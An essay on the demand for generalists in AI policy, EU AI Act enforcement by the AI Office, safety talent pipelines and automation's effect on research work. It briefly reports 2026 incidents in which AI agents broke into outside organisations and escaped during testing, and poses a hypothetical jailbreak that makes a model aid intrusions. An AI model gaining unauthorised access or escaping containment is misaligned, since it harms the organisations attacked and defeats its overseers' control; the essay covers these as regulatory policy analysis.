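# Generalists in AI policy: the case for people who combine technical, policy and operational work, and how Europe recruits and trains them

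## What a generalist in AI policy does

A generalist's job in AI policy combines at least two of three things: understanding the technology, working on policy and running operations. Operations is the work that keeps an organisation going, such as hiring, budgets, contracts, events and project management. A specialist's job depends mainly on deep knowledge of one discipline, such as machine learning, law or information security.

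AI policy covers the rules that governments make for artificial intelligence and the institutions that apply them. It overlaps with AI governance, which also includes the rules that companies adopt for themselves, and with AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The same charities, think tanks and funders often work on all three. Some people who hire in these fields say that generalists are now harder to find than researchers. Testing that claim requires knowing which kind of generalist they mean, because the word covers at least three different jobs.

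### Three jobs under one word

The translator reads the results of model evaluations, which test what an AI model can do, and explains to officials what they mean for a rule or decision. Chloé Touzet does this kind of work as policy lead at SaferAI, a non-profit. In summer 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most widely usable AI models, was about to gain its enforcement powers. By Touzet's count, only about 35 people there worked on enforcement. Touzet argued that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and could start with cyber risks, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. This advice combines a technical judgement about where the danger lies with an administrative one about what so small a staff could handle.

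The operator runs programmes and organisations. They find venues, hire staff and spot funding shortfalls months ahead. Many operators in AI safety do field-building, which is work that enlarges or improves the field, such as running fellowships, recruiting, advising people on careers and making grants.

The coordinator is a senior lead who gets lawyers, engineers and officials to work on the same problem. One experienced professional moving into AI safety from another career illustrated the role with two invented organisations. At the first, researchers present a good result at a technical conference and other researchers build on it. At the second, the same result also goes to a policy lead who works out its implications, a lawyer who drafts text for a regulation, a communications lead who arranges publicity, and regulators whom the policy lead already knows. This happens because someone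 at the second organisation has the standing to set all these people to work.

Most published arguments that generalists are in short supply use the word in the operator's sense. Staff at two organisations that launched a residency for generalists in 2026 apply it to operators, field-builders, programme managers, grantmakers and recruiters. They list founders, communications professionals, chiefs of staff and senior operations people separately, although their summary counts founders and chiefs of staff as generalists. Two career-changers who interviewed AI safety organisations about hiring that year use the word for people with deep expertise in operations, research management and building organisations. Their definition includes some coordinators, but its emphasis on deep expertise fits poorly with the everyday sense of "generalist", which suggests breadth.

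Neither group treats the translator as the central role. The AI Office does not recruit under the label "generalist". The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists, economists and administrative assistants among its staff. A charity's unfilled programme-manager post is therefore not evidence that governments lack people who understand AI.

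### Hard operations, soft operations and a list of roles

The staff behind the residency divide operations work into two kinds. Hard operations need a professional skill, such as finance, law or human resources. An experienced accountant can usually do the accounts of an AI safety charity without having read anything about AI. Soft operations, such as programme management or talent management, need judgement about the field and what people in it call context, meaning knowledge of AI risk, the organisations working on it and their aims. A fellowship manager who chooses between two applicants, or decides which research topics deserve a workshop, is making a decision about AI safety.

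The boundary is less clear than the two names suggest. Someone managing the writing of a training course can hire an expert for the content and handle the timetable, staffing, budget and quality without knowing the subject. One of the residency's organisers, answering such objections, said the difference lies in how much the person in the job decides alone. A programme manager at a small organisation makes strategic choices every week, while one at a large organisation needs less context because colleagues make many of those choices. Two employers advertising for a "programme manager" can therefore need quite different people, which is a problem for anyone counting vacancies by title.

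The two interviewers went further and sorted the roles they call generalist into five clusters.

| Cluster | Typical work | Examples of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and people | Strategy, priorities, coaching, workplace culture | Executive director, chief of staff, team lead, executive assistant |
| Operations and systems | Finance, HR, logistics, IT, legal compliance | Operations manager, finance and operations lead, office manager |
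| Delivery of products, research and programmes | Scoping projects, keeping to timelines, coordinating people | Research manager, programme manager, product manager, event lead |
| Talent and community | Hiring, onboarding, outreach, partnerships | Recruiter, community builder, partnerships manager |
| Insight and communication | Light research, documents, external communications | Policy or research coordinator, communications manager, grant writer |

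The list is useful mainly because it is concrete, but it also shows how broadly the word "generalist" is used. It includes a finance lead, though finance is clearly a specialism, and its only policy role is a coordinator's post in the last cluster. A reader of the interviewers' work objected that every one of these jobs is a specialism and that "generalist" here just means "not technical". The interviewers had already conceded that the term can play down specialised skills, but they keep it as shorthand for a group of non-technical roles. The objection seems right about the individual posts, but it has less force against the research manager or the chief of staff, whose work does cross several disciplines.

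A rival view, from a contractor who runs operations for a training provider's start-up programme, defines generalists by a disposition, like optimism, instead of by a list. On this view, a generalist looks for the most important unsolved problem, works backwards from the goal and picks up whatever skills the job needs. The contractor's examples include two people who took on tasks nobody had advertised. A participant in the 2026 residency saw that people in AI safety struggled to find suitable jobs and began matching them with openings. An organiser noticed that arguments about regulation were making no progress on social media and brought the people having them together in person.

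The contractor accepts that a technical researcher can also be a generalist by this definition. The contractor also grants that the training organisations are describing a real need for people in particular posts when they use the word. The two ideas of a generalist address different questions and need different evidence. Employers can count their vacancies, but they don't advertise one for a problem nobody has noticed. If the contractor is right about what matters, hiring data will miss a good part of the work, and it will be hard to say how much.

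### Who employs them, and how people get in

Think tanks and advocacy groups hire translators to write briefings and talk to officials. Regulators need people who can read a company's technical answer and judge whether it meets a legal duty. AI companies need people who can get a correct answer from the engineers and put it in a form that the lawyers can send, because a provider that gives the Commission deficient information risks a fine. Charities that run courses and fellowships employ most of the field-builders. Funders hire grantmakers, who have to judge a technical proposal, the people behind it and the budget at the same time.

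A talent pipeline is the sequence of courses, fellowships and placements through which people enter a field. AI safety research has a clear one. A student might take an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, attend ARENA (a machine-learning engineering bootcamp), do a part-time mentored project through SPAR and a full-time fellowship at MATS, then apply for a junior research post. Many people don't make it through, but their record at each stage helps the next programme or employer assess them.

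Some policy fellowships lead to a placement, a fixed period of paid work at a host organisation, usually funded by the training programme. Operators have had no equivalent. They have typically run a good student group at a university and hoped that a field-building organisation would notice. The two interviewers heard repeatedly that a personal connection was the most reliable way into operations and other generalist posts, and they found that organisations filled these posts mostly from within the field.

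### From a research finding to a regulator

National authorities enforce the EU AI Act's rules on most AI systems, while the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). These are models usable for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with lighter duties for most open-source models. Some models count as posing "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to a guide to the Act from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk,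 these duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, require changes or a withdrawal, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, which does this work on the Commission's behalf, had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, Soares reports.

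Suppose a university team finds a cheap way to make a general-purpose model help with computer intrusions, which it normally refuses to do. The team has measured how often the method works on a set of test prompts. Several things have to happen before the AI Office acts on the finding.

| Step | Work for a specialist | Work for someone who connects |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the finding | Reproduce the attack, measure how often it works, try other versions of the model | Put the lawyer's later questions to the researchers now |
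| Identify the legal duty | Read the Act against the facts | Find the facts the lawyer needs |
| Draft a proposal | Check that the suggested measure would work | Choose what to ask for and write it plainly |
| Find the right official | Little | Nearly all of it |
| Prepare legal text | Nearly all of it | Keep the technical claims true as the wording changes |
| Handle the press | Write and place the story | Settle with everyone what stays secret, and until when |

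The work of connecting researchers and lawyers starts early, because an attack's success rate does not by itself establish a ground for legal action. One ground for formal action under Article 90 of the Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 90*, is that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". To show this, the researchers have to say who could use the attack and what damage it could do, which requires a different experiment from the one they ran. The lawyer needs details that a paper on the attack may well leave out. One is whether the provider has placed the model on the EU market, because if not, the Act's duties probably do not reach it. Another is whether the model was released before 2 August 2025, in which case the provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The lawyer also needs to know whether training passed the threshold for systemic risk. If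 it did not, and the Commission has not designated the model on other grounds, the duty to assess and reduce such risks does not apply.

Choosing what to ask the AI Office for takes some knowledge of how it prefers to work. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office first holds a technical compliance dialogue with the provider about how the provider assesses and reduces risk, and uses formal powers where the talks fall short. A memo that suggests five precise questions for the next round of talks would therefore probably be more effective than one that opens by demanding a fine.

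Finding the right official is hard because none of the AI Office's reporting tools quite fits an outside research team. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three. The complaint tool is for AI systems that the Office supervises, which would include a chatbot sold by the company that built the underlying model. The whistleblower tool is for people who work with providers, and the third is for businesses that build on someone else's model. The team could also approach a national authority, which may ask the Commission to use its powers. The Future of Life Institute thinks a member of the public might be able to complain to such an authority about a model, but that reading of the Act still needs confirmation.

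Another route is through the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. If a simple majority of them agree, the panel can issue a "qualified alert", and the Office must decide within two weeks whether to use its powers. A third of the members can authorise a weaker step, a request that the Commission seek documents from the provider, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) sets out. The members' names are public and most of them work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, so a university team may already know one. A machine-learning researcher could spend weeks working out these routes, which someone who knows Brussels will see in an afternoon.

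An alert is a fairly short legal text that must give a contact point at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The European Commission has more to draft under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). If officials want to test the model themselves, their decision must specify the technical means of access, the components, the conditions and the deadline. They may ask for source code or for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and may require the provider to switch off logging that would let it watch the test. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. A lawyer cannot write that decision without an engineer who knows which access the test needs, and the engineer has to understand why the decision should not ask for everything. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and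 allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In an urgent case, it can order interim measures based on initial evidence of an infringement, including keeping the model off the market.

A newspaper story may make officials act faster, but publishing the method too early gives it to attackers. Members of the panel have signed declarations of confidentiality, so they cannot brief journalists on what they learn there. A press officer knows how to place a story, but deciding when it should run requires weighing the researchers' wish to publish, the provider's progress on a fix and the state of the file in Brussels.

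Several people can share this connecting work, but someone has to do it, and it is the part of the table that no discipline trains people for. A lawyer who has learned some machine learning could do much of it, and so could a small team whose members talk every day.

A similar case reached the AI Office in 2026, though it began with incidents at the companies themselves. In July an AI agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de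 sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

By October the Commission was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient (Constantin, *AI must remain under human direction*, 2026). The Office wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of, which is a question for engineers. Lawyers disputed whether the Act applies at all, because it exempts research and the agents had escaped during testing. The answer may well depend on technical details, such as how far the model under test differed from one already on sale. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. Five days later Henna Virkkunen,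 the commissioner responsible, said in Dublin that enforcement had begun, without naming either company.

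## The case that generalists are the scarcest people in the field

In April 2026, the staff behind the new residency made the fullest argument that AI safety is shorter of generalists than of researchers. They argue that an organisation with money and ideas can usually find a good researcher, but that projects stall because nobody suitable is available to run them. They don't claim that a good programme manager does more good than a good researcher.

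The organisers estimate that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven programmes for other kinds of work would train some 300. They also estimate that the few programmes with places for field-builders lead to only five to ten hires a year.

The organisers report that a research post attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a post outside research may attract hundreds of applications but often only between zero and five from people who meet the basic requirements. Those requirements are commitment to the mission, a fair knowledge of the field and general competence.

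They blame this on the lack of a pipeline for operators. No programme produces graduates whom employers would trust without a track record. Employers won't give important operational jobs to untested beginners, so beginners can't prove themselves. Hiring runs through friends and referrals, which worked better when the field was small. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* describes a similar problem across the field, where skilled people who need work cannot find a role, and calls it an "employment marketplace failure".

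The organisers also think the shortage will get worse. They believe the field already has more good policy and technical ideas than governments and AI companies have the capacity or will to carry out, so an extra researcher outside the top tenth adds less than before. They expect funding to grow over the next two or three years, and the field will need people to spend it well. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, offers some outside support for this point, counting only a few dozen people worldwide who make grants in the field, too few for its current needs. The organisers also think AI may take over safety research sooner than most other work.

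### What the hiring evidence can bear

The organisers had run training programmes for two years, hired staff themselves, and spoken to about 30 senior people across the field in the previous six months, so few people are better placed to notice a shortage. But they cite no recent hiring results because they had not asked employers for permission to disclose them, so outsiders can't check how often a post drew five suitable applicants or none.

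The comparison also covers different kinds of employer. The figures for research posts come mainly from technical and policy non-profits and think tanks, while those for other posts also include field-building charities. A small, little-known charity might attract weaker applicants for any job, including research. A better test would compare research and non-research posts with similar pay at the same organisation.

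The organisers had an interest in the answer too, since the article that made the argument also invited applications to their residency. The best-known figures therefore come from a group that needed funders and applicants to agree with it. They may still be right, as people who believed there was a shortage of generalists would naturally start a programme to train some.

The size of the shortage depends on what counts as a qualified applicant. The posts the organisers had in mind required more knowledge of AI safety than an introductory course provides. If employers dropped that requirement, the shortage would shrink, but they disagree about whether they could safely do so. Many people are willing to do the work, as about 1,500 applied for the residency's 15 to 30 places. Employers say they can't find people who are willing, competent and knowledgeable about the field all at once.

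The two career-changers who interviewed AI safety organisations that spring, independently of the residency, found less consistent evidence of a shortage. One interviewee, who matches candidates with employers, said that about half the roles they handled in a year were close to operations. The leader of a small, established research organisation said that finding such people was not among its main problems, as a referral had recently filled its last difficult post. Both accounts can be true, since a well-connected organisation may never notice the shortage, partly because it hires the people others are looking for.

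Zurek agrees that operational posts are among the hardest to fill and adds that senior operators are the scarcest of all. Organisations want a head of operations who is both experienced and committed to the mission, but most candidates they meet are only one or the other. Without a competent head of operations, an organisation may be unable to take on more researchers. However, Zurek's evidence is not fully independent of the residency organisers'. It includes articles that several people in the field published in the same month and five unpublished interviews with operations staff, and one of the residency's organisers commented on a draft.

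BlueDot Impact, which runs courses for people entering the field, then repeated the claim without its caveats. On its event page, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, it told prospective participants that generalists were the field's biggest talent bottleneck "right now" and that "two recent analyses" supported this. The evidence was a few dozen conversations and some employers' recollections of recent hiring rounds, but someone who read all these claims within a few weeks could easily have thought that a large body of research had settled the matter.

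### What the fellowship count measures

The figure of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows is an estimate of training places, projected partly from data that end in late 2024. It includes places in part-time programmes such as SPAR and full-time ones such as MATS. Many people attend more than one programme, as young researchers are usually advised to do, so the number of individuals must be smaller.

The count implies seven or eight research places for each place in another programme. The organisers also estimate that a few thousand people work as AI safety researchers and a few hundred do the other jobs, a ratio of perhaps ten to one. On these rough numbers, the field trains generalists in about the same proportion as it already employs them. There may still be a shortage, but showing one would take evidence about vacancies, which the number of fellowships doesn't provide.

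The count is an even weaker guide to AI policy, because policy training appears on both of the organisers' lists. The research list includes policy research fellowships, such as those at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The non-research list includes the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for AI policy work in Europe, and Horizon, which does so in the United States. The other five non-research programmes are for journalists, communicators, organisers of university groups and, in two cases, entrepreneurs. None of the seven mainly trains programme managers or chiefs of staff. The count of seven against 20 therefore understates the gap for operators and overstates it for policy people.

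Zurek found 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy roles, and guesses that the number who finish them each year is, taken together, "in the mid-hundreds". That would be more than the organisers' total for all seven non-research programmes. Young people who want to work in AI policy therefore have programmes to apply to, though the route is less developed than the one into technical research.

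Within policy, unpublished hiring data that Zurek cites suggest demand for translators, who combine technical understanding with knowledge of policy, and for experienced political operators. A few governance fellowships also left places unfilled, possibly because too few applicants met the standard. But many technical fellowships did too, so unfilled places don't show that policy people are scarcer than technical people.

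Zurek is more uncertain about governance than about any other part of the field. The most comprehensive public account of what governance employers want is from 2023, before the EU AI Act became law. The evidence that a fellowship needs a manager is therefore stronger than the evidence that a European regulator needs someone who can translate between technical and policy work, although the second claim may be just as true.

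BlueDot Impact's podcast episode *AI Safety Needs More Generalists* describes how one generalist entered European AI governance from outside the field. David Conrad, an Australian entrepreneur, ran a nationwide chain of premium pet resorts before burnout, the pandemic and a growing sense of responsibility led to a move from start-ups towards AI governance. Meaningful work was hard to find without a technical background, but mentors, courses and other people in the field helped. Conrad eventually chose field-building over direct policy work and helped to build Talos.

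Conrad thinks governance needs more entrepreneurial people to build teams that can steer advanced AI. Someone who starts a training programme can help place many policy analysts, while a single analyst adds only one person's work to a think tank. Talos fellows, for example, have gone to think tanks, government bodies and EU institutions. The reasoning is sensible, but it favours people who have already built something. Conrad had already run a national business, which a recent graduate hasn't done, and an interview with someone who got in doesn't show how many similar people tried and gave up.

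### How the field came to train mostly researchers

*AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* (Clay, 2025) offered an explanation eight months before the residency's organisers made their case. Clay had completed a selective fellowship for school-leavers, then spent six months applying to further programmes without success. After about 30 hours of research, Clay knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety, but only three were for non-researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants.

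Most of the people Clay spoke to agreed that the field needed other skills more urgently than research. Clay also cites a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and from which many AI safety organisations came. The leaders rated leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit.

Clay argues that the problem starts with selection. Research fellowships admit a few percent of applicants, and some of those admitted later move into advocacy or management, where they are probably using their second-best skill. Someone at the 94th percentile in research would be rejected, even though they might be at the 99th percentile in government work. These percentiles are invented, but the argument holds whenever the two skills are only loosely related.

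Newcomers also take the available programmes as a sign of what the field values, so they aim for research fellowships even when their odds would be better elsewhere. A fellowship then helps them later in their careers. Clay imagines two applicants for a senior management job. One did a research fellowship, became a researcher and was promoted to manage others. The other took an MBA, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. Because employers recognise the fellowship, Clay expects many to see the first applicant as more committed to the mission, even if the second has set up a local AI safety group in the evenings.

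An experienced hirer who read the post would also choose the former researcher, for a different reason. This hirer had taught technical people to manage, but didn't believe anyone could teach the MBA graduate enough about the technology to set priorities well. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed. The mathematician had once taught mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation, and all of them dropped out.

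One failed course is weak evidence, and operations tasks such as booking a conference venue don't require mathematics. The objection matters more for translators and research managers. If it is easier to teach policy to a machine-learning graduate than machine learning to a policy graduate, research fellowships are a reasonable place to find future translators, and the imbalance Clay describes does less harm in AI policy than in operations.

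Another reader suggested why operations has so few places for beginners. A weak research intern mostly wastes a mentor's time, but a weak operations intern can do an organisation real damage by, say, missing a payroll deadline or mishandling a visa. This would explain why employers have been slow to offer operations internships even though they complain that they can't find staff. It also means a new training programme will not help much unless it persuades an employer to take the risk.

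### The operations shortage of 2018

People in the same circles had announced a similar shortage eight years earlier. *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* (Todd and Duda, 2018) argued that operations was among the most valuable work anyone could do in effective altruism or in reducing existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future).

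*Operations management*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, which also published their article, reports a 2017 survey in which leaders of effective altruism organisations named the skills they most needed, both in their own organisations and across the movement. Operations and machine-learning expertise each scored 23 in total. Good judgement combined with wide knowledge scored 41, management and "generalist researchers" 33 each, and government and policy expertise 29. The generalists here were researchers who could take on many subjects, so the survey supports the 2026 claim less directly than the shared word "generalist" suggests.

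The guide's explanation would also fit 2026. Funding had grown faster than organisations could hire. Many organisations were growing from teams of five, which can manage with few systems, to teams of 30, which can't. Operations work brought little recognition because people notice it mainly when something goes wrong. The movement attracted philosophers and software engineers more readily than administrators. 80,000 Hours also found that hiring people from outside the movement usually went badly, except for jobs such as accounting and legal advice.

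The organisation later added a note to the 2018 article saying that the shortage had eased. More people had become interested in operations, partly because of the article. Employers were finding it easier to hire from outside, several recruitment rounds had gone well, and there was more competition for the remaining vacancies.

By early 2022 the shortage seemed to be back. Someone working in policy asked in an online discussion whether it was worse than ever, and a recruiter at a large funder replied that more than ten organisations or projects had recently reported trouble hiring operations staff. Another respondent, who had worked in operations for two years, rated the need for chiefs of staff and personal assistants to senior people at nine out of ten, and the need for junior project managers at five.

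One person who had hired for two remote organisations had never seen a shortage. They now regularly received more than 100 applications for operations roles, with about ten strong candidates per round, up from two or three in 2018. Location probably explained the difference, since other employers wanted people to move to San Francisco, London or Oxford for a salary well below what a technical job there would pay.

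This history makes the 2026 claim more believable, because a similar shortage has appeared before when money arrived quickly. It also suggests that such a shortage can ease within a couple of years, which is less time than it takes to build a career. And it raises the question of pay, which the residency's organisers barely discuss. 80,000 Hours wanted operations staff to earn more than similarly skilled colleagues in other roles, to make up for the lack of recognition. According to Zurek, technical posts in AI safety still typically pay better, which is one reason organisers of university groups aim for them. If an employer can't find an operations manager at the current salary, that doesn't prove there are no suitable candidates, because a higher salary might attract one.

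### If AI takes over research first

If the organisers are right about automation, generalists would become even scarcer. AI would produce research cheaply, but people would still have to choose projects, talk to officials and get organisations to cooperate, so a student training as a researcher would be preparing for work that was about to disappear.

At the end of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Their organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with strategic judgement, interpersonal skills and the ability to direct AI systems. They said demand was already growing for "Amplifiers", MATS's term for people who support research, manage projects across organisations and turn technical work into action, especially in policy.

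But the interviewees did not expect researchers as a group to lose out. Most of the technical organisations thought that people who can open up new lines of research would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experiments. These organisations also found that experienced engineers got more from AI tools than juniors did, because they could recognise badly designed code that juniors often accepted. MATS calls this the "automation paradox", in which the standard for human contributors rises as AI does more of the work.

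These forecasts come from a small group, with few interviews in governance, and MATS had not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report had held up. AI has improved a lot since the interviews, so the forecast of two to five years may be too slow. The direction of the forecast is easier to test than its timing, because programmers have already been through an early version of this change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are packages of proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before accepting. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The paper attributes roughly a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own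 use of AI. The rest of the rise occurred across all developers at once, and the study could not determine how much of it came from AI.

The company's pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check, and human review did not keep up. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, automated review rose from about 19% to about 84% of pull requests.

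Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written code was not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues warn that these measures of quality would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The company they studied also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so a typical firm would probably see a smaller rise in output.

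In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. For developers who had moved through all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the gains from AI shrank at almost every step towards a finished product.

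| What developers produced | Level after adopting the tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak link" model, in which each stage combines work from the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low, so extra work from the previous stage can't easily make up for missing human effort.

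A simplified version shows what this means. Let A be the work that AI delivers to a stage and H the human effort spent on it, give them equal weight and set both to 1 at the start. With an elasticity of 0.25, the output of the stage is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21%, and even making A infinite raises it by only 26%. Different weights would change this ceiling but not remove it. The only way to exceed it is to add human effort or make that effort unnecessary.

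Applied to AI safety, this supports the organisers' view that making research easier to produce won't lead to much action by itself. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the software firms. The number of new apps rose after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces they examined. Officials also have limited attention, so ten times as many policy papers will not get ten times as many readers. This is only an analogy, though, and Demirer and colleagues caution that their estimates may not apply to work other than software.

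The bigger difficulty is that the programmers' bottleneck was reviewing code, which is largely specialist work. Suppose AI lets a university team find ten ways to misuse a model in the time it once took to find one. A machine-learning researcher or security engineer has to confirm that the ten attacks work and are distinct. Somebody else has to decide which two are worth raising with the AI Office and how to present them. Both kinds of people become scarcer, and we can't tell from either study which shortage would be worse.

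Employers may also accept less human checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Human review of pull requests with no sign of AI involvement stayed at about 80%. Among the most heavily automated contributors ("fleet operators" in the study), it fell below 30%, compared with about 50% for the same category in early 2024. The evidence is weaker for ordinary AI-assisted work. Its review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the results were weighted by contributor. So organisations short of human judgement sometimes use less of it instead of hiring more people.

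The same could happen to operations, where much of the daily work is as easy to automate as junior programming. AI agents can answer routine emails, update project plans, compare venues, draft contracts and chase late invoices. 80,000 Hours advised employers long ago that the easiest operations jobs to outsource were those with clear steps and results a manager could easily check. Those jobs are also the easiest to give to an agent. If one programme manager with good software can run two fellowships, the same number of fellowships needs fewer programme managers, and part of the shortage disappears without anyone being trained.

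The residency's organisers could answer that they meant soft operations, such as choosing fellows, rather than invoices. This is the work they find hardest to staff. An agent can help with the background reading, but a funder or an official will usually want to deal with a person who has a reputation to lose. This answer is persuasive for senior posts but less reassuring for beginners, who have traditionally learned to make such decisions by doing the routine work first. If agents take over that routine work, employers will want generalists who already have good judgement, and a junior person will find it harder to become one.

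## The case for specialists and for multidisciplinary teams

Experienced people are scarce in research too, so critics can argue that the field's main shortage is of depth rather than generalists. Others think the word "generalist" lumps together several professions, or say that an organisation can get the breadth it needs by putting specialists in one team.

### Depth in research and security

MATS Research found in 23 interviews at the end of 2025 that a lack of senior people to supervise others was a major constraint on technical organisations, and that money didn't remove it. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the work suffers, and an organisation that grows too fast can overwhelm its staff. Employers therefore turn away promising juniors and look for people who can set their own research agenda and contribute immediately. Some of the larger organisations had enough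 capacity to grow but were constrained by internal limits on headcount.

Kairos and Constellation, the two organisations behind the 2026 residency for generalists, say that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants and other posts almost none, but they don't separate junior research posts from senior ones. There may be dozens of people who can run experiments under supervision but hardly anyone free to supervise them. The two organisations also call the supply of strong researchers "far from solved".

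MATS runs a research fellowship, so it has an interest in the answer. But many of the people it trains are juniors, so a finding that employers can't absorb more juniors is not obviously convenient for it to publish. The evidence is a summary of impressions, with no count of how many interviewees expressed each view.

Some expertise comes only from years in industry. At the leading AI companies, one group tests new safety ideas and another builds them into products. The second group has to make a model less likely to produce harmful output without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to MATS, nobody can study this work outside the companies, which mostly give it to engineers they already employ.

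Information security is another example. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI companies' posts on the 80,000 Hours job board required security skills. Regulators need some of the same people, yet very few programmes train them. Demand may change now that AI models can find and exploit software flaws themselves, though Zurek didn't try to predict how. In policy, deep expertise often means experience in government, which MATS's interviewees named as a key gap.

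A defender of generalists can reply that a shortage of supervisors is partly a shortage of managers. Zurek lists research manager among the hardest senior posts to fill and notes that research managers needn't be great researchers. A good manager can plan projects, keep them on schedule and notice when a junior researcher is stuck, which leaves the senior researcher more time for the science.

The reply is only partly right, because someone still has to decide whether a question is worth asking and whether the answer is correct. MATS describes this ability, which researchers call "taste", as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. A research manager can help a senior researcher get more done but can't replace them.

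### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

AI changes quickly, and it seems plausible that depth matters more in fast-changing fields. The end of the Soviet Union provided an unusually good test of this idea. Soviet mathematicians had gone further in some subfields than in others, but their government restricted travel and publication abroad, so foreign colleagues knew little of their work. From 1989, that work suddenly became available, so some subfields sped up for reasons unrelated to what mathematicians elsewhere had been doing. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) used this sudden change to compare specialists with generalists.

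They followed 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union between 1980 and 2000. To decide who was a generalist, they looked at how each person's papers from the 1980s were spread over 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics. If s₁ to s₃₃ are the shares of a person's papers in each subfield, the index of breadth is

D = 1 − √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₃₃²).

Mathematicians who had published in a single subfield scored zero and counted as specialists. The generalists were the top tenth, with scores above 0.290. The "fast" group were the mathematicians whose earlier papers were most concentrated in the subfields where Soviet work had been strongest, such as integral equations.

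The main measure of output counted each paper as one plus the number of citations it later received. After the collapse, specialists produced about 22% less than generalists in the slower fields and about 43% more in the faster fields. The paper's estimate for the faster fields is a relative gain of about 83%, but that gain is measured from the specialists' deficit in the slower fields (0.78 × 1.83 ≈ 1.43). The figures below combine these estimates, comparing each group's later output with its own earlier output and setting generalists in slower fields to 100.

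| | Slower fields | Faster fields |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

Most of the reversal came from the generalists, who did much worse in fast fields than in slow ones. The specialists did only about 16% better in fast fields.

The result holds up well within mathematics. Teodoridis and colleagues repeated the analysis on 4,076 people, pairing each specialist with a generalist who had a similar publication record before the Soviet collapse, and found slightly larger effects. They saw no sign that the change had begun before 1989. They also found the same pattern in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition with immigrants for jobs doesn't explain it.

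The generalists probably struggled partly for social reasons. Those in fast-moving fields had about 31% fewer collaborators than those in slow-moving fields, relative to their earlier numbers, while specialists in fast-moving fields had more. Teodoridis and colleagues think generalists found it harder to keep up and to attract the partners and attention they needed to act on what they understood.

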